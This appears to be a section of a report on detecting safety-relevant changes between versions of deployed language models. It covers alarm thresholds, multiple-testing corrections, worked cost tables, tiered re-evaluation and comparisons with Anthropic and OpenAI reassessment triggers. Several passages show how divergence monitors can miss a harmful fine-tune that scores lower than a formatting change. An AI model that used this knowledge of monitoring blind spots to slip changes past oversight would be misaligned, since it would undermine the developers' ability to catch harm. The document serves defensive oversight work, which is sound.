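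Continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold. Chauvin and colleagues' logprob monitoring covered 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. At a 5% limit, unchanged endpoints would have produced about 19,000 false alarms. If the scores followed a bell curve, a threshold 4.5 standard deviations above the mean would have reduced this to about one. Chauvin and colleagues chose 12 standard deviations to avoid false alarms on noisy endpoints. Such a strict threshold suits a study that reports suspected changes by named companies. A safety tester who can investigate an alarm with little effort would accept more false alarms to detect smaller changes.

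Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose the alarm threshold is a five-point fall in refusals, and four updates each lower refusals by two points. If the tester compares each update only with the previous one, there is no alarm, although refusals have fallen by eight points in total. Comparing each update with the version that went through the safety evaluations would raise an alarm at the third update, when the total fall reaches six points. Chauvin and colleagues also suggest trying an industrial quality control method called CUSUM charts. These add up how far successive scores exceed their usual level, so a small but persistent excess eventually triggers an alarm.

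### Correcting for many tests

A tester who calculates five measures on each of eight strata runs 40 tests per update. If the false-alarm limit is 5% per test, an unchanged model will produce two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.00125 here. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related.

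The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the average share of flagged results that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05k/40. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as changes. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.003 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005, so the procedure flags three results, while Bonferroni flags one.

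Bonferroni is the better choice if any flag triggers a full evaluation, because a single false alarm is then enough to cause an unnecessary one. If the flags only determine which strata to examine more closely, Benjamini–Hochberg is usually better, since each false alarm adds just one small follow-up test.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the measures overlap, as two text distances calculated from the same responses do. The tester can avoid this by calibrating all 40 tests together. The tester compares the old version with itself many times, records the smallest of the 40 p-values each time, and then sets the limit at the value that only 5% of these minimums fall below.

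### Scoring past updates

The noise floor contains no information about harm. To find out how well an alarm identifies harmful updates, a developer can apply it to past ones:

1. Collect pairs of successive versions that both went through the full safety evaluations.
2. Label an update harmful if the second evaluation changed a safety judgement, for example because harmful responses rose above the limit for release.
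3. Run the divergence check on each pair.
4. For each possible threshold, count the share of harmful updates that it catches and the share of harmless ones that it flags.

Most developers will have few harmful updates to learn from. If an alarm caught 6 out of 10 harmful updates, its estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88%. Even an alarm that caught 10 out of 10 could miss a quarter of harmful updates in the long run.

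Developers can add examples by deliberately altering a model. Chauvin and colleagues designed TinyChange with graded changes because they think auditors should be able to set the threshold according to the size of change they want to detect. However, a larger change on TinyChange is not necessarily more harmful, so developers can use the benchmark to calibrate an alarm's sensitivity but not its ability to identify harm. Deliberately harmful versions would help with this, though they may be easier to detect than an accidental fault in a real update.

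A developer can also set a tolerance by reference to the effects of known changes. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues tried tolerances from 0.0038, the effect of different sampling settings, to 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and a version that other developers had tuned to refuse less. A developer who chose the upper value would accept any change smaller than the effect of that tuning.

### Whether a larger divergence means more harm

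A single threshold is most useful if harmful updates tend to score higher than harmless ones. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Such a test would rank a varied set of real updates by a general divergence score and compare the ranking with independent measurements of harm.

The closest evidence comes from Richter and colleagues, who found that average toxicity and two measures of distance from the original model rose together across seven variants of Llama 3. But they calculated both distances from toxicity scores, so this agreement is unsurprising and does not show that a distance between whole responses, which also reflects length and layout, would rank the models in the same way. The studies of forgetting and of API accuracy used more general distances and found only loose relationships between distance and performance.

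A hypothetical example shows how the ranking can fail. A formatting update raises the share of responses with bullet points from 20% to 80% on every prompt. The embeddings of the two layouts are 0.3 apart, so the energy distance is 2 × 0.3 × 0.6², or 0.216. A small harmful fine-tune makes the model answer half of the dangerous requests it always refused before. These requests make up 2% of the prompts, and the embeddings of refusals and answers are 1.0 apart. The energy distance on those requests is 2 × 1.0 × 0.5², or 0.5, but the average over all prompts is only 0.01. The formatting update's average is therefore about 22 times that of the harmful fine-tune.

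Reporting the dangerous requests separately reverses the order, because 0.5 is more than 0.216. But if the fine-tuned model answered only 20% of those requests, its energy distance on them would be 0.08, and the formatting update would rank higher again if it also changed the layout of refusals. The change in refusal rate ranks the two updates correctly in both cases, because a refusal with added bullet points is still a refusal. A threshold for harm should therefore use labelled behaviour in the relevant stratum, while general distances should serve only to detect that something has changed.

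### A worked decision

Suppose that 2% of a developer's updates are harmful, and that the alarm catches 60% of these and also goes off for 30% of harmless updates. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 updates, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless updates | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Total | 306 | 694 | 1,000 |

An update that triggers an alarm has a 3.9% probability of being harmful (12/306), compared with 1.2% (8/694) for one that doesn't. The alarm is informative, but about 96% of alarms are false, and 40% of harmful updates trigger no alarm.

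These probabilities do not settle what to do, because the decision also depends on costs. If a full evaluation always finds the harm, re-evaluating is worthwhile when

probability of harm × cost of missing it > cost of a full evaluation

The table gives the total expected loss from three policies over 1,000 updates, measured in full evaluations. It leaves out the divergence check, which adds comparatively little.

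| Cost of one missed harmful update | Re-evaluate every update | Re-evaluate only after an alarm | Never re-evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 evaluations | 1,000 | 466 | 400 |
| 50 evaluations | 1,000 | 706 | 1,000 |
| 200 evaluations | 1,000 | 1,906 | 4,000 |

The alarm affects the decision only if a miss is as bad as having to run between about 26 and 87 evaluations. If a miss is as bad as 50 evaluations, the developer should re-evaluate only after an alarm. At 20, even an alarm does not justify re-evaluation. At 200, the developer should re-evaluate every update, because even the 1.2% chance of harm without an alarm is too high. For a failure that could help someone build a chemical weapon, the ratio is likely to be far above the range where the alarm matters, so the absence of an alarm would not justify skipping the evaluation.

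The best threshold also depends on how bad a miss is compared with running an evaluation. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 80% of harmful updates but flag 60% of harmless ones. If a miss is as bad as running 50 evaluations, the lower threshold is worse, with a total equivalent to 804 evaluations instead of 706. If a miss is as bad as running 80, the lower threshold is slightly better, at 924 instead of 946.

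All of this depends on the alarm's estimated accuracy. If the 60% detection rate came from catching 6 out of 10 past updates, the true rate could be as low as 26%, which is below the 30% false alarm rate. The probability of harm would then be 1.7% after an alarm and 2.1% without one, so an alarm would be weak evidence that the update was safe. A developer with so few examples should not rely on the exact probabilities.

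### What triggers re-evaluation in current policies

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for when they will reassess their models' risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The table lists the main triggers for reassessment.

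| Company | Trigger | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last Risk Report | Publish a new report covering all public models and some internal ones | Time |
| Anthropic | Public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | Publish an analysis of that model's risks | Capability gain |
| Anthropic | An internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining this | Assessed risk |
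| OpenAI | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting a model's risks | Carry out a risk assessment, then update the model's report as appropriate | Capability, use or incidents |
| OpenAI | Six months | Decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models | Time |
| OpenAI | Release of an updated model, or reason to believe that its risks have materially changed | Possibly run "lighter-touch" evaluations | Type of change, or assessed risk |

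None of these triggers is a measured difference between the outputs of two versions. OpenAI's framework uses legal compute thresholds to help determine which models the rules cover, rather than when to re-evaluate them. Google DeepMind's original Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

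OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's older policy on severe risks, focuses on capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded under this policy in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It based this conclusion on internal evaluations and expert assessments, which tested the dangerous ability directly. Comparing outputs on ordinary prompts could not have replaced these tests.

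Rules based on capability can miss an update that makes a model less safe but no more capable. If Anthropic released such an update, the rule for public models would not require a separate analysis, and the next Risk Report could be up to six months away. One reason OpenAI can give at its six-month review for leaving a report unchanged is that the model's capabilities have not materially changed. A model that had become more willing to help with an attack could meet that condition. OpenAI would still have to act if it had reasonable grounds to think its earlier case for accepting the risks no longer held, but it would first need evidence of the change. These are minimum commitments, and both companies also test models outside them.

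Time-based rules have a different weakness. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once completed a round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline because its teams were still refining their methods for drawing out the model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality evaluations. With a longer interval, however, more updates can reach users between evaluations.

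Divergence scores could fit into OpenAI's framework without a new rule. A high score on safety prompts could count as a reason to believe a model's risks have changed, which may lead to a lighter evaluation. OpenAI also says it records the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification for accepting a model's risks. A specified fall in refusals on a fixed set of dangerous requests could be one of those conditions.

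### Tiered procedures

In a tiered procedure, an alarm from a small test leads to targeted tests of the behaviours that seem to have changed, and a full evaluation follows only if those tests give a bad result. Richter and colleagues propose their test, which needs a few hundred samples, as a screen that would help developers focus the larger evaluation.

The saving can be large, but harmful updates that raise no alarm in the first tier never get further testing. In the invented example, suppose the targeted tests cost a tenth as much as a full evaluation, catch 90% of harmful updates and flag 10% of harmless ones. These rates are the same whether or not the alarm has gone off. A missed harmful update costs as much as 50 full evaluations.

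| Procedure for 1,000 updates | Full evaluations | Harmful updates missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation after every alarm | 306 | 8 | 706 |
| Targeted tests after every alarm, then full evaluation if they flag a problem | 40 | 9.2 | 531 |
| Targeted tests on every update, then full evaluation if they flag a problem | 116 | 2 | 316 |

Adding targeted tests after the alarm reduces the cost from 706 to 531. Running them on every update reduces it much further, because the alarm misses 40% of the harmful updates, which then go untested. With these figures, waiting for an alarm before running the targeted tests saves money only if a missed harmful update costs less than about 20 full evaluations.

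The result would be different if the targeted tests were expensive or the alarm missed very little. But running a few hundred prompts with a refusal classifier costs little compared with an expert evaluation, so most developers can afford to run their most important safety prompts after every update. The divergence alarm is another reason to investigate, particularly for changes the targeted tests do not cover.

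### Deciding by type of change

A developer can also decide whether to re-evaluate based on the kind of change it made, without using the score. For example, new training would always lead to re-evaluation, while a hardware replacement would not. The advantage is that the model is re-evaluated after training even if the only behaviour that changed is one the test prompts don't cover.

The type of change can matter more than the alarm. Suppose 10% of retrained models are harmful but only 0.2% of changes to serving software are, and the alarm is as accurate as before for both. A retrained model that raises no alarm then has a 6.0% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.4% for a software change that raises one. A developer who relied only on the alarm would investigate the software change and release the retrained model.

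The alarm should be more accurate for changes that aren't supposed to affect outputs. If only 1% of harmless software changes set it off, an alarm raises the probability that a change is harmful from 0.2% to 10.7%.

Rules based on the type of change can also fail, because developers may misjudge which changes are harmless. The most toxic model in Richter and colleagues' experiment came from training on ordinary tasks, so a rule exempting such training would have excluded it from re-evaluation. Rules about planned changes would not have triggered a test for unplanned faults such as Anthropic's serving bugs. Customers and outside auditors usually do not know what type of change has occurred, so a divergence alarm may be their only trigger for re-evaluation.

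One workable policy uses the type of change to set the minimum amount of testing and lets the score add to it but never reduce it:

| Change | Minimum testing, whatever the score | Response to a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware or serving software | Divergence check against the evaluated version | Stop the rollout and find the cause |
| Quantization, system prompt or safety filters | Divergence check and targeted safety tests | Full evaluation of the affected strata |
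| Fine-tuning or other further training | Targeted safety tests, including prompts related to the training data | Search for unexpected differences, then full evaluation |
| New base model, or access to powerful new tools | Full evaluation | More tests where the outputs changed most |

The developer should write down the thresholds and responses before seeing the score, since it is easy to find reasons to dismiss an alarm when a release is due. It should also fully evaluate a random sample of the updates that would otherwise get only the minimum testing. Without this sample, it would learn about false alarms but rarely about harmful updates that the alarm missed. In the invented example, a random 10% of the updates without an alarm would be about 69 evaluations, with a 43% chance of including none of the eight harmful ones. A developer would therefore need several such samples, or records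 shared with other developers, to estimate how often its alarm misses harmful updates.
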